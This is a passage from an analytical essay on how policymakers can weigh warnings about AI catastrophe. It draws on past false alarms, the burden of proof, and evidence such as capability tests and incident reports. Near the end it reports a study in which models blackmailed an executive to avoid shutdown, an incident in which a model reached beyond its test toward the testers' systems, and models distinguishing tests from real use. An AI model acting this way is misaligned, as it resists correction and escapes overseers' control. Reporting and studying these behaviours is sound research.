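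The restrictions gave researchers time to test the fear. At the US National Institutes of Health, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues put the genes of a mouse tumour virus into a laboratory strain of the bacterium and fed the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected, although tiny amounts of the virus itself infect mice easily. The institutes began relaxing their rules in 1979, and biologists have since done a great many such experiments without causing a known epidemic.

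So this danger was not real, at least in the form people feared. But the false alarm only paused some experiments for several months and made others inconvenient for a few years. The tests also covered only particular genes in a weakened strain. In 2001, Australian researchers added one mouse gene to the mousepox virus and found that the modified virus killed even some vaccinated mice.

### The millennium bug

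The Y2K warnings are harder to judge. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so engineers expected them to mistake 2000 for 1900. Some systems failed early, such as the tills at a Michigan greengrocer's, which crashed in the late 1990s when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. The economist Ed Yardeni gave a 70 per cent chance of a global recession. Governments and companies spent perhaps $300 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. One of the worse failures was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

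The quiet New Year in 2000 could mean that the Y2K repairs had worked or that most of the danger had been imaginary. To tell which, one has to look at people who made few repairs. The economist John Quiggin did this and pointed out that countries, small firms and schools that had prepared little also had few serious problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that these places relied less on computers and often used software that suppliers had already fixed for other customers.

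Engineers who set computer clocks forward in tests found real errors, so the Y2K bug was real. Quiggin's comparison suggests that much of the money spent on fixing it was wasted, but nobody ran a controlled trial in which some banks left their programs unfixed.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

These cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. The largest attempt at a systematic count comes from the European Union. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes on hazards that people might have prevented by acting sooner. Most of its cases are missed warnings, where people failed to act on a real danger, as Hansen and Tickner acknowledge in their chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They looked for false alarms, where people acted on a danger that turned out not to be real.

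Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts on regulation for examples of governments acting against a minor or non-existent risk, and found 88 alleged cases (*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, 2007). According to Dialogue Earth, only four turned out to be false alarms, while in about a third there was scientific evidence of a real risk. The four were saccharin, food irradiation, a blight of American maize and the swine flu of 1976. The swine flu case shows that false alarms can hurt people. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million Americans against a pandemic that never came, and the vaccine probably gave several hundred of them a paralysing nerve disease.

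If about 29 of the 88 cases were real and four were false alarms, the false alarms make up 12 per cent of the settled cases. They are under 5 per cent of all 88, but that is not the rate at which warnings prove false, because well over half of the cases are in neither group. In some of these the science is still unsettled, and in others the alarm never led to any regulation, so it could not count as a regulatory mistake however wrong it was.

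Critics also objected to how Hansen and colleagues decided that a risk was real. The critics said the team sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements, or counted the absence of a known safe dose as evidence of danger.

Opponents of regulation had supplied many of the 88 cases as examples of needless fear, so the finding that about a third were real risks counts against their argument. But a list of disputed warnings is weak evidence about warnings in general, because it leaves out those everyone now accepts and those everyone has forgotten.

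The sponsoring agency also has an outlook, since it exists to inform environmental policy, which the EU's treaties base on precaution. Critics see precaution as a blunt instrument for killing new technologies, as Cambridge Network notes. Some contributors had taken part in the disputes they described. Herbert Needleman, whose research helped to show that lead harms children, co-wrote the chapter on leaded petrol. He was right about lead, but a collection written by people whose warnings proved correct will contain few false alarms. Nearly all the cases also concern chemicals, food or disease, where investigators had some data from the start, and few involve anything as unfamiliar as an AI system more capable than people.

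### Why a simple success rate misleads

In a hypothetical set of 100 warnings, 40 are true. Governments act on 30 of the true ones and prevent the harm. They ignore the other ten, and disaster follows. Someone who counts disasters will conclude that only 10 per cent of the warnings were true, when the real figure is 40 per cent. If people then forget 50 of the 60 false warnings, a historian who carefully investigates the remaining 50 will find that 40 were true, a success rate of 80 per cent, which is double the real figure.

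A warning that prevents harm can later look like a false alarm. The warning about CFCs avoided this only because governments were slow to act. If they had banned CFCs everywhere in 1975, there might have been no ozone hole, and Molina and Rowland might now appear on lists of people who frightened the public for nothing. Books about ignored warnings often make a different error, which is to overlook warnings that proved wrong. Bayesian Investor (2018), reviewing Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy's *Warnings*, noted that it gives only a little attention to failures such as Y2K and the population bomb, and doubted that its advice would help anyone avoid similar mistakes.

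Economists judging business forecasters learned to take false warnings into account, because a forecaster who predicts a recession every year will predict every recession that happens. *Recognition Patterns of Business Analysts*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, argues that a forecasting record should count for less if the forecaster caught every downturn only by ignoring the risk of false warnings.

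Warnings can be worth heeding even if most prove false. In 2003, about three in four American tornado warnings were false alarms, according to *False alarms and close calls*, and the weather service aimed only to cut the proportion to 70 per cent by 2010. An hour in the cellar is a small inconvenience compared with being caught by a tornado. The paper also questions the common belief that false alarms make people ignore the next warning. Slowing AI for years would be a far greater burden than an hour in the cellar, so a government would want better odds, but it need not require that most such warnings come true.

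People can only ever see forecasts of extinction fail, because nobody would survive to see one come true. Survival is still evidence, as the supervolcano example showed, but its strength depends on what the forecaster said. Mueller complains that people who put the risk from AI at 10 per cent within a decade will be able to claim in 2036 that they were "90 percent right". He is correct that surviving one decade is only weak evidence against such a forecast. If someone starts with even odds between the 10 per cent forecast and no risk, surviving the decade lowers the probability that the forecast is right from 50 to about 47 per cent.

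If thirty unrelated forecasts each gave a 10 per cent chance of disaster and no disaster followed, that would be good evidence against them, because the chance of escaping all thirty would be only about 4 per cent if they were right. But Mueller's examples are mostly of people who were sure. Hans Morgenthau, for instance, did not believe that anything could prevent a nuclear war. Such failures are good evidence against certainty but much weaker evidence against a forecast of 10 per cent. Some of the alarm may also have helped to prevent disaster. Mueller approves of a *New York Times* editorial that says society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, and fear of nuclear war was presumably one reason people decided to.

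Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) takes a more careful view of these lists. It argues that so many people have expected technology to destroy civilisation, and their ideas have spread in such similar ways, that something other than the evidence must be influencing them. But it adds that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately. The lists are therefore only a reason to start with a low prior, as with claims that this time is different.

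### Pinker and Alexander on each other's forecasts

Two writers argued about this in public in the autumn of 2026. One of them, the psychologist Steven Pinker, has long argued against predictions of doom. In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he complained that people had added enslavement by robots to an older list of dangers that included overpopulation, pollution and nuclear war. He thinks such predictions do harm, because people who expect the world to end may stop trying to improve it.

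On 20 September, the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, challenged Pinker to a debate with money at stake. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He called most of the extinction scenarios preposterous, described debates as a spectator sport, and asked whether bets shouldn't be about verifiable predictions instead of what an audience finds persuasive.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered by checking Pinker's own predictions. He accused Pinker of doubting since 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022 they had disagreed about language models that could not add one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures and Pinker guessed they would not, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning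 and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Models have since gone from failing at such puzzles to solving the Navier–Stokes problem.

In his November reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) points out that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, and that AI 2027 named 2027, then about six weeks away, as its most likely year. He grants that the forecasters' median dates were somewhat later. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, gives Pinker a point for calling such odds "moods with decimal points".

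Alexander's list is fair evidence about AI progress. Sceptics who ask for a track record should accept that reassurances have a track record too, and Lovelock's reassurance about CFCs was as wrong as Ehrlich's prediction of famine. But as with the tournament forecasters, Pinker's mistakes about what AI can do don't show that he is wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

Pinker's use of the date is weaker, because the passage he quotes from AI 2027 has the AI release its biological weapons in mid-2030. Humanity's survival through 2027 would therefore not contradict even that ending, though the forecast of superintelligence could fail that year. Pinker's point about the odds is stronger, since Alexander's one-in-five estimate has no date and nothing that happens next year could count heavily against it.

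Some people who take the danger seriously have recognized this problem. The forum post *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that they pause and reconsider if 2028 feels basically like the time of writing, though it acknowledges that this test is imprecise. Recht doubts that even successful forecasts would prove much. He calls scenarios like AI 2027 "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what companies with trillions of dollars are trying to build. If so, correctly predicting next year's models mainly shows that the forecaster paid attention to the companies' plans, and is little evidence for the parts of the scenario that nobody planned.

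### What the better warnings had in common

Neither credentials nor mathematics separated the good warnings from the bad. Ehrlich was a respected biologist, and the researchers who followed Molina and Rowland had computer models, as did the builders of World3.

Molina and Rowland's warning differs most clearly from Ehrlich's in that other people could check its steps before the harm occurred. If the balloons had found no ClO, the theory would have been in serious doubt by 1977. Ehrlich offered a trend and a conclusion, with little that anyone could test before the famine either came or didn't. Teller's fear and the one behind Asilomar also each depended on a step that scientists could settle, with a calculation for Teller's and experiments on mice for Asilomar's.

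The accuracy of these warnings also depended on whether they assumed people would fail to adapt. Chlorine reacts with ozone regardless of what people think, but farmers facing a shortage plant better wheat, and banks facing a deadline fix their software. Warnings that leave out such responses tend to overstate the harm, unless the danger arrives too quickly for people to respond or they have no reason to.

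The sounder warnings also led to measures that people could adjust as they learned more. The Asilomar rules became looser after the tests, and the Montreal Protocol became stricter as the evidence grew. Ehrlich's forecast did not allow for such learning, because he had declared that remedies would fail.

Such differences are easy to find once the outcomes are known, and half a dozen famous cases can't show that they would apply to other cases. A better test would start from a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew which were true. An American project of this kind, described in the grant database Grantome, set out to re-examine more than 40 public alarms from 1947 to 1973 and look for hallmarks of the valid ones. That list would still leave out warnings that never alarmed the public.

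Warnings about AI differ in how much of them can be tested in advance and how much depends on people's reactions. Laboratories can test the steps towards an AI-designed pathogen one at a time, much as chemists tested the theory about CFCs. Some of the steps towards losing control of AI can be tested in this way too, but the outcome also depends on whether companies and governments would notice the trouble and correct it in time. Pessimists who assume that nobody would react risk repeating Ehrlich's mistake, but his failure is reassuring about AI only if people would have as long to react as India's farmers did.

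## Can the standard ever admit a warning about something new?

Balloon flights supported Molina and Rowland's theory that CFCs destroy ozone before anyone had observed ozone loss. A government that acted only on observed harm would have had to ignore that evidence. Critics of the demand for a track record argue that such a government would never act on the worst dangers.

### The exclusion argument

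Their argument runs as follows:

1. Governments should act against a harm only after somebody has observed an instance of it.
2. Nobody can observe a novel harm until it happens for the first time.
3. Some harms, such as human extinction, leave nobody able to act after the first time.
4. Governments should therefore never act to prevent those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises however likely the harm is, so someone who accepted them would do nothing about a risk of extinction, whether the chance was one in a billion or nine in ten. In 2024, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described the difficulty more simply: "ideally we will never have evidence of such catastrophes happening in the wild".

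Whether a harm is novel depends on how broadly people describe it. Nobody has seen AI wipe out humanity, but an AI system did go out of control and do damage in the hacking of Hugging Face. Depending on whether they are sceptical or worried, people can describe the feared harm narrowly enough to exclude every precedent or broadly enough to always find one.

Few harms are as final as extinction. If governments wait for a driverless car to kill someone before they act, they can still protect everyone but the first victims. Waiting might even work for the worst dangers if a smaller disaster of the same kind were sure to come first. Tyler Cowen's advice to buy put options relies on a similar assumption, since the options pay out only if a period of great alarm comes before extinction.

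A rule that counts only observed instances of a harm is too strict even for dangers that hardly anyone disputes. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, yet governments pay astronomers to look for asteroids. Weaker standards allow for such dangers by accepting theories with tested parts, analogies with similar cases, or precursor evidence, meaning observations short of the harm itself that are more likely if the danger is real. A warning about something new can meet any of these weaker standards, so the objection that demanding a track record excludes all such warnings applies only to the strict rule.

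### Who holds the strict standard

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects statements from people who want AI policy to rest on evidence. Some concern SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the kind the bill described, which was mass casualties or weapons. Taken literally, this standard would allow a law against mass casualties only after they had occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill, wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", but he did not hold the strict standard, since he also said that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

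Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would leave the law alone until people understand "the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems", meaning the risks AI adds. Experiments could measure some of those without waiting for a disaster. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford University, asked for observed harm when he said there "really hasn't been massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. But researchers can count cases of discrimination, so the harm he was discussing could meet his standard. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors ask for "a high evidentiary standard" only if governments want "highly committal policy", which implies that a less committal policy would need less evidence.

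Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sound strict in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), where they write, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." But in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they grant that "by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late" and accept the theory of asteroid impacts. Cowen has said he wants a tested model or a market price.

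So the strict standard has few defenders among these critics. A weaker standard can still become strict in practice if a critic says that theory would count and then rejects every theory about AI. One way to check for this is to ask critics to name, in advance, an observation that would change their minds. Transformer suggests that those who refuse may simply not want regulation. People who are worried about AI should likewise be able to name an observation that would reassure them.

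### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

When Cowen asks for a model, he invites people to forecast the danger. But in an essay published on Marginal Revolution and then in The Free Press, he denied that anyone could forecast it (Cowen, 2023).

He argues that most Americans alive today have lived in a bubble "outside of history", knowing only their country's dominance and no radical technological change, and that AI will end this. He compares AI to the printing press, which helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody in Gutenberg's day foresaw these effects, just as nobody foresaw where fire or fossil fuels would lead. Even so, he thinks anyone replaying history would choose the press again "in a heartbeat".

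Cowen concludes that the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely" and extinction is a distant possibility like every other future. He also thinks that arguing about the far future biases people towards doom, and more so the longer they talk, because destroying things is easier than creating them. A story in which everything ends needs only one step ("boom!"), while a story in which society adapts has more parts than anyone can list. This bias is real. Paul Ehrlich, for example, failed to allow for better wheat.

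Cowen then considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without any idea whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground, in "ongoing stasis," is impossible because the calm period is ending anyway. He argues that AI at least brings benefits, including help against other existential risks and a longer American lead over China, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement. "So we should take the plunge," he writes, although he supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it.

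### Alexander's reply, and an answer to it

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He reads Cowen as arguing that AI will be fine because nobody can predict anything about it. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but that would hardly be a reason to relax.

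Alexander considers three stronger versions of the argument and rejects each. The first is that things that kill everyone are so rare that only strong evidence should raise the probability. He replies that the rate depends on the reference class, and he gets about 100 per cent by counting the times a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor in human evolution. The second gives extinction a 1 per cent chance because it is one of a hundred possible futures. By that reasoning, anyone could halve the danger from an alien starship by making up another hundred stories about it, such as one in which the aliens' religion obliges them to hand out gingerbread. The third is that people should treat a claim as false until someone proves it. Against this, Alexander recalls doctors saying there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the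 question.

Alexander's own rule for total ignorance has the same flaw as the hundred futures. He would give a 50 per cent chance to a statement he knows nothing about, such as that bloxors are greeblic. If he were equally ignorant about whether bloxors were entirely red, entirely green or entirely blue, he would have to give each 50 per cent, for a total of 150 per cent. Ignorance alone doesn't produce a probability, high or low. Alexander's main point still holds, because Cowen needs some other reason to call the danger distant, but Alexander also needs one for his own estimate of 33 per cent.

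The best answer to Alexander is Cowen's reply about the plane, which Alexander does not discuss. A decision should depend on the difference between the chance of extinction if companies press ahead and the chance if they slow down. Someone with no idea which is larger could reasonably treat the difference as zero and choose by the visible benefits, without committing a fallacy.

However, this argument works only if people are equally ignorant about both options, and Cowen does not show that they are. Slowing down is not the same as stopping, and a passenger who has to fly can still ask for another inspection. Cowen also makes his own judgements about how a radical technology will play out. He expects the good to "considerably outweigh the bad", sees no case for letting China get ahead, and rules out treaties. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues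 that a treaty between the United States and China on superintelligence is possible. The interview also lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual among the errors people make about AI.

People can sometimes foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can predict who will win but not which moves the grandmaster will make. Those who fear AI think that losing control to a more capable system is predictable in the same way. But the comparison holds only if the system will be working against people, which is one of the points in dispute.

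### When any fear will do

Giving up the strict standard would also be risky. If a frightening story were enough to justify a ban, people who fear vaccines could use that rule as easily as people who fear AI.

Philosophers call an extreme case of this Pascal's mugging. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2009. In a version with invented figures, a stranger demands £5 and threatens otherwise to kill ten billion people in another universe by magic. The victim puts the chance that this is true at one in a quadrillion and values a life at £1 million. The expected loss from refusing is

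10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁰ × £1,000,000 = £10,

so paying looks like a bargain. If the victim lowers the probability a thousandfold, the stranger can add as many people to the threat as it takes.

Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. Some cap how bad an outcome can be, some assign lower probabilities to larger threats, and some ignore very small probabilities. A simpler reply is that a second stranger might threaten to kill the same people if the victim *does* pay. Without evidence for either threat, the two cancel out, and the victim might as well keep the £5.

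Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar trap in arguments that count everyone who might ever be born. If 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, a one in a billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of ten million lives, yet no forecaster can tell a risk that small from zero. Most warnings about AI do not depend on such numbers. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent, or about 1 in 260, implies an expected loss of about 30 million lives among the eight billion people alive today. Critics can still object that the 0.38 per cent has no sound basis, but a risk of that size would be too large to ignore.

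In Narayanan and Kapoor's own alien example, they announce an 80 per cent chance that aliens will land within ten years, and readers would rightly ask for evidence. People would be right to worry about Alexander's starship because astronomers had seen it. Advanced AI falls between these cases, since powerful systems exist and companies are building stronger ones, but nobody has established what those will do.

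The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to make a rule for acting without proof. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes it in *Precautions & nature* (2008) as advice to avoid steps that create a risk of harm until someone has established that they are safe. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argued that in its strongest form the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every choice creates some risk, including doing nothing.

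*The Paralyzing Principle*, published by the Cato Institute, gives the example of arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the limit then in force might have killed more than 100 people a year, so the precautionary principle forbids keeping it. But a stricter limit raises water bills, and people left with less money for food and medicine may die as well, so the principle also forbids tightening it. A government that applied the principle to AI could not allow a new model, because it might help a terrorist, and could not delay the model either, because it might help find a cure.

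Sunstein accepts some precaution. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, he agrees that spending money to prevent an unlikely disaster makes sense, as governments do against terrorism, and that the principle might serve as "regulatory insurance". He later defended narrower principles for catastrophic and irreversible harms that also require governments to weigh the risks a precaution creates. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a much weaker version of the principle. It only forbids governments to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This in effect rejects the strict standard, but it does not specify how much evidence is enough.

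### Who has to prove what

If nobody can establish how large a risk is, the decision whether to restrict AI depends heavily on who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue from individual freedom, put the burden on people who want restrictions and call it "asymmetric". They require those people to answer the suspicion that their risk estimates are too high, but set aside the possibility that the estimates are too low. One reader objected that uncertain estimates can be wrong in either direction, and that governments should also check whether their policies would help if the risk turned out to be high.

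In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan took a more graded position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but want stronger justification for more "extraordinary" measures. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm occurs, falls on people who would not do the harm themselves, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson thinks AI has dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee, and that these justify keeping some products off the market.

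Their caution comes partly from history. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, which later made online banking possible, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend money on resilience, such as security testing for hospitals and power grids and better screening of synthetic biology orders. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI, and governments can adopt them without agreeing on the probability of extinction. But the measures mainly defend against misuse, and would do less against an AI system that had escaped everyone's control.

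The opposite view is that whoever creates a risk must show that it is small, as governments already require of companies that make medicines and aircraft. People who would bear the risk from AI have not consented to it, so an argument from freedom can also support this view. Developers also know more about their systems than anyone else does. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers don't share much of their information about training data, safety problems and internal tests, and they have more capable systems than the public can use.

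A developer could try to meet the burden with a safety case, which Bengio and colleagues define as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe" in a particular context. But they report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. If the burden of proof were absolute, developers who carried it could never release a frontier model, and governments that carried it could never restrict one.

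In practice, some companies have accepted part of the burden. In 2025, several released new models with added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They added these safeguards without waiting for an attack.

### Tobacco, fossil fuels and missing evidence

Casper and colleagues cite history as a reason to distrust calls for more evidence. They print three quotations side by side and ask readers to guess which are about AI. In one, a cancer doctor tells Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, from 1990, the physicist Fred Singer calls climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Only the third, from Lofgren's letter, is about AI. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific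 proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The resemblance is a good reason to ask who gains from delay, but it does not show that the people demanding a track record for AI risks are wrong. Someone who doubted the swine flu alarm of 1976 could have used the same words and been right. Tobacco is also a poor match for AI, because by 1965 researchers had already linked smoking to lung cancer in large numbers of people, and the industry was dismissing an existing track record. Global warming is a closer match, because Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal would warm the planet, long before anyone detected the warming.

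Casper and colleagues' stronger argument is that the evidence itself is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After its Bing chatbot threatened some users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can train a language model not to insult a group of people, but the model may still associate that group with worse things in ways that are harder to detect. One study found that many tests for harmlessness mostly reflected how capable a model was.

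Researchers may also overlook harms to people unlike themselves. Western work on fairness, for example, tends to focus on race and gender, which leaves out much of what divides people in India, such as caste. Money may also influence what researchers overlook. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023.

A run of successes can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before the 1986 disaster, and Casper and colleagues think those flights helped persuade people to neglect safety warnings. Nine safe flights rule out only a risk above 28 per cent per flight, by the equation behind the rule of three.

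Some biases instead raise estimates of the danger. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who already fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting or AI safety research.

Casper and colleagues want governments to require developers to provide the missing evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a rule that packets must list nutrition facts is process regulation. They argue that ignorance about a risk can justify postponing a ban but is a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner.

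They propose 15 measures of this kind. Developers would have to register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, let outsiders assess them too, document their security and shutdown procedures, and report serious incidents. Governments would set up research institutes and protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare one developer's safety documents with another's. By their count, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place in February 2025, while Britain and the United States each had only one, the government institute. They doubt voluntary reporting would be enough, because lawyers advise companies not to write dangers down in case the documents turn up in court.

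They call the downside of a registration rule practically negligible, since at worst it would create some unnecessary paperwork. This slightly understates the downside, because paperwork burdens a small company more than it does Google, although a threshold based on a system's cost or computing power would exempt most small companies. They answer the objection that reporting could lead to heavier regulation by saying that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers it was needed.

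The two sides are closest on rules that would produce evidence. It is hard to demand evidence and defend opposing such rules. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research among the measures that both sides support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises where AI researchers around the world agree, also calls for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure".

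### The evidence dilemma

Collecting evidence takes time, and AI may change before the evidence arrives. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early on weak evidence may adopt useless or harmful rules that may be hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to the danger.

Their report, published in February 2026, is the second edition of a review that began with the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It makes no policy recommendations. Casper and Kapoor were in its writing group, and Narayanan and the economist Daron Acemoglu were among its senior advisers, so people on both sides of the dispute contributed to it.

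Evidence is slow to arrive partly because tests are unreliable. Models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. In one study, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Few outsiders can repeat a company's work, because the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful competitor. Major laws usually take years to pass, while the best systems improve from month to month.

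Only people who accept partial evidence face this dilemma, because under the strict standard a government always waits for the harm. How hard the choice is depends on the measure. If a government requires companies to register their models and the danger turns out to be imaginary, the companies have done some unnecessary paperwork. If it halts AI research for ten years on the same evidence, patients may have died for lack of a drug that AI would have found. The hardest choices are over measures that do serious harm themselves and work only if they come early.

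Transformer suggests deciding on the response before the evidence arrives. Under an "if-then commitment", a model that reached a specified ability, such as standing in for an expert adviser on biological weapons, would trigger safeguards agreed in advance. Until then, developers would only have to make plans and test their models. A new danger could therefore trigger safeguards before it had hurt anyone, but a purely hypothetical one would not. Agreeing on the rule early also matters because lawmakers who waited for the ability to appear, and then took two years to pass a law, might be too late. But this approach depends on tests that can detect the ability, and Bengio and colleagues report that current tests do not do this reliably.

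## Evidence available before a catastrophe, and when to wait for it

Anyone who wants safeguards in place before a harm occurs has to rely on evidence that appears earlier. Such evidence supports the claim of danger only if it is more likely when the danger is real than when it is not. Even an alarming observation leaves the odds unchanged if it is equally likely either way.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will soon help novices make a dangerous pathogen, and a new model then passes a test of laboratory planning (all figures here are invented). If the model had an 80 per cent chance of passing if the danger is real and a 40 per cent chance if it is not, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the forecaster's probability rises to 18 per cent. If a pass was likely either way, at 95 and 90 per cent, the probability rises only to 10.5 per cent. A failure on that easier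 test would have been stronger evidence than a pass, lowering the probability to about 5 per cent.

Forecasters make the same distinction. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters considered how different results would change the probability they gave to AI progress tripling in speed. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median expert would put the chance at 20.5 per cent and the median superforecaster at 18 per cent. Both groups thought it would be much less informative if AI beat people on day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected that to happen by 2027.

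### Tests, demonstrations, incidents and trends

Capability tests measure whether a model could do something harmful if it were asked to or tried to. The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading models. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed about half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2025, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. Failure on such a test is reassuring if the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed, since nobody can use a model to do what it cannot do. A pass is weaker evidence of danger, because people may never misuse the ability.

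Laboratory demonstrations provide evidence of what models tend to do. In "Agentic Misalignment" (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave 16 models control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict with the model's assigned goal, blackmail almost disappeared.

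Incident reports come from real use, but counts of them are hard to interpret. Stanford's AI Index recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled over about the same period, so the count could have risen that much even if the systems were becoming safer. A detailed account of one incident can be more informative than the total. AISI once gave a model a hacking test that a setup error had made impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on a service on the open internet to try to reach the institute's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but it had gone well outside the test in pursuit of a goal, and such behaviour is more likely if loss of control is a real danger.

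The best-known measured trend is the growth of METR's time horizons, which AI 2027 also used. The figures here are for a 50 per cent success rate, not 80 per cent. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports a newer estimate for recent models, with horizons doubling about every three and a half months, or growing roughly 10 times a year. Epoch AI, a research group, found that three of its four measures of AI progress had sped up since 2023, but it could not determine the rate because several curves fitted each measure well.

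This evidence is becoming less precise as the models improve. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for the model before it. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95 per cent interval for this estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

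### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of the internal records that could show whether AI is speeding up AI research, and METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

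Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain.

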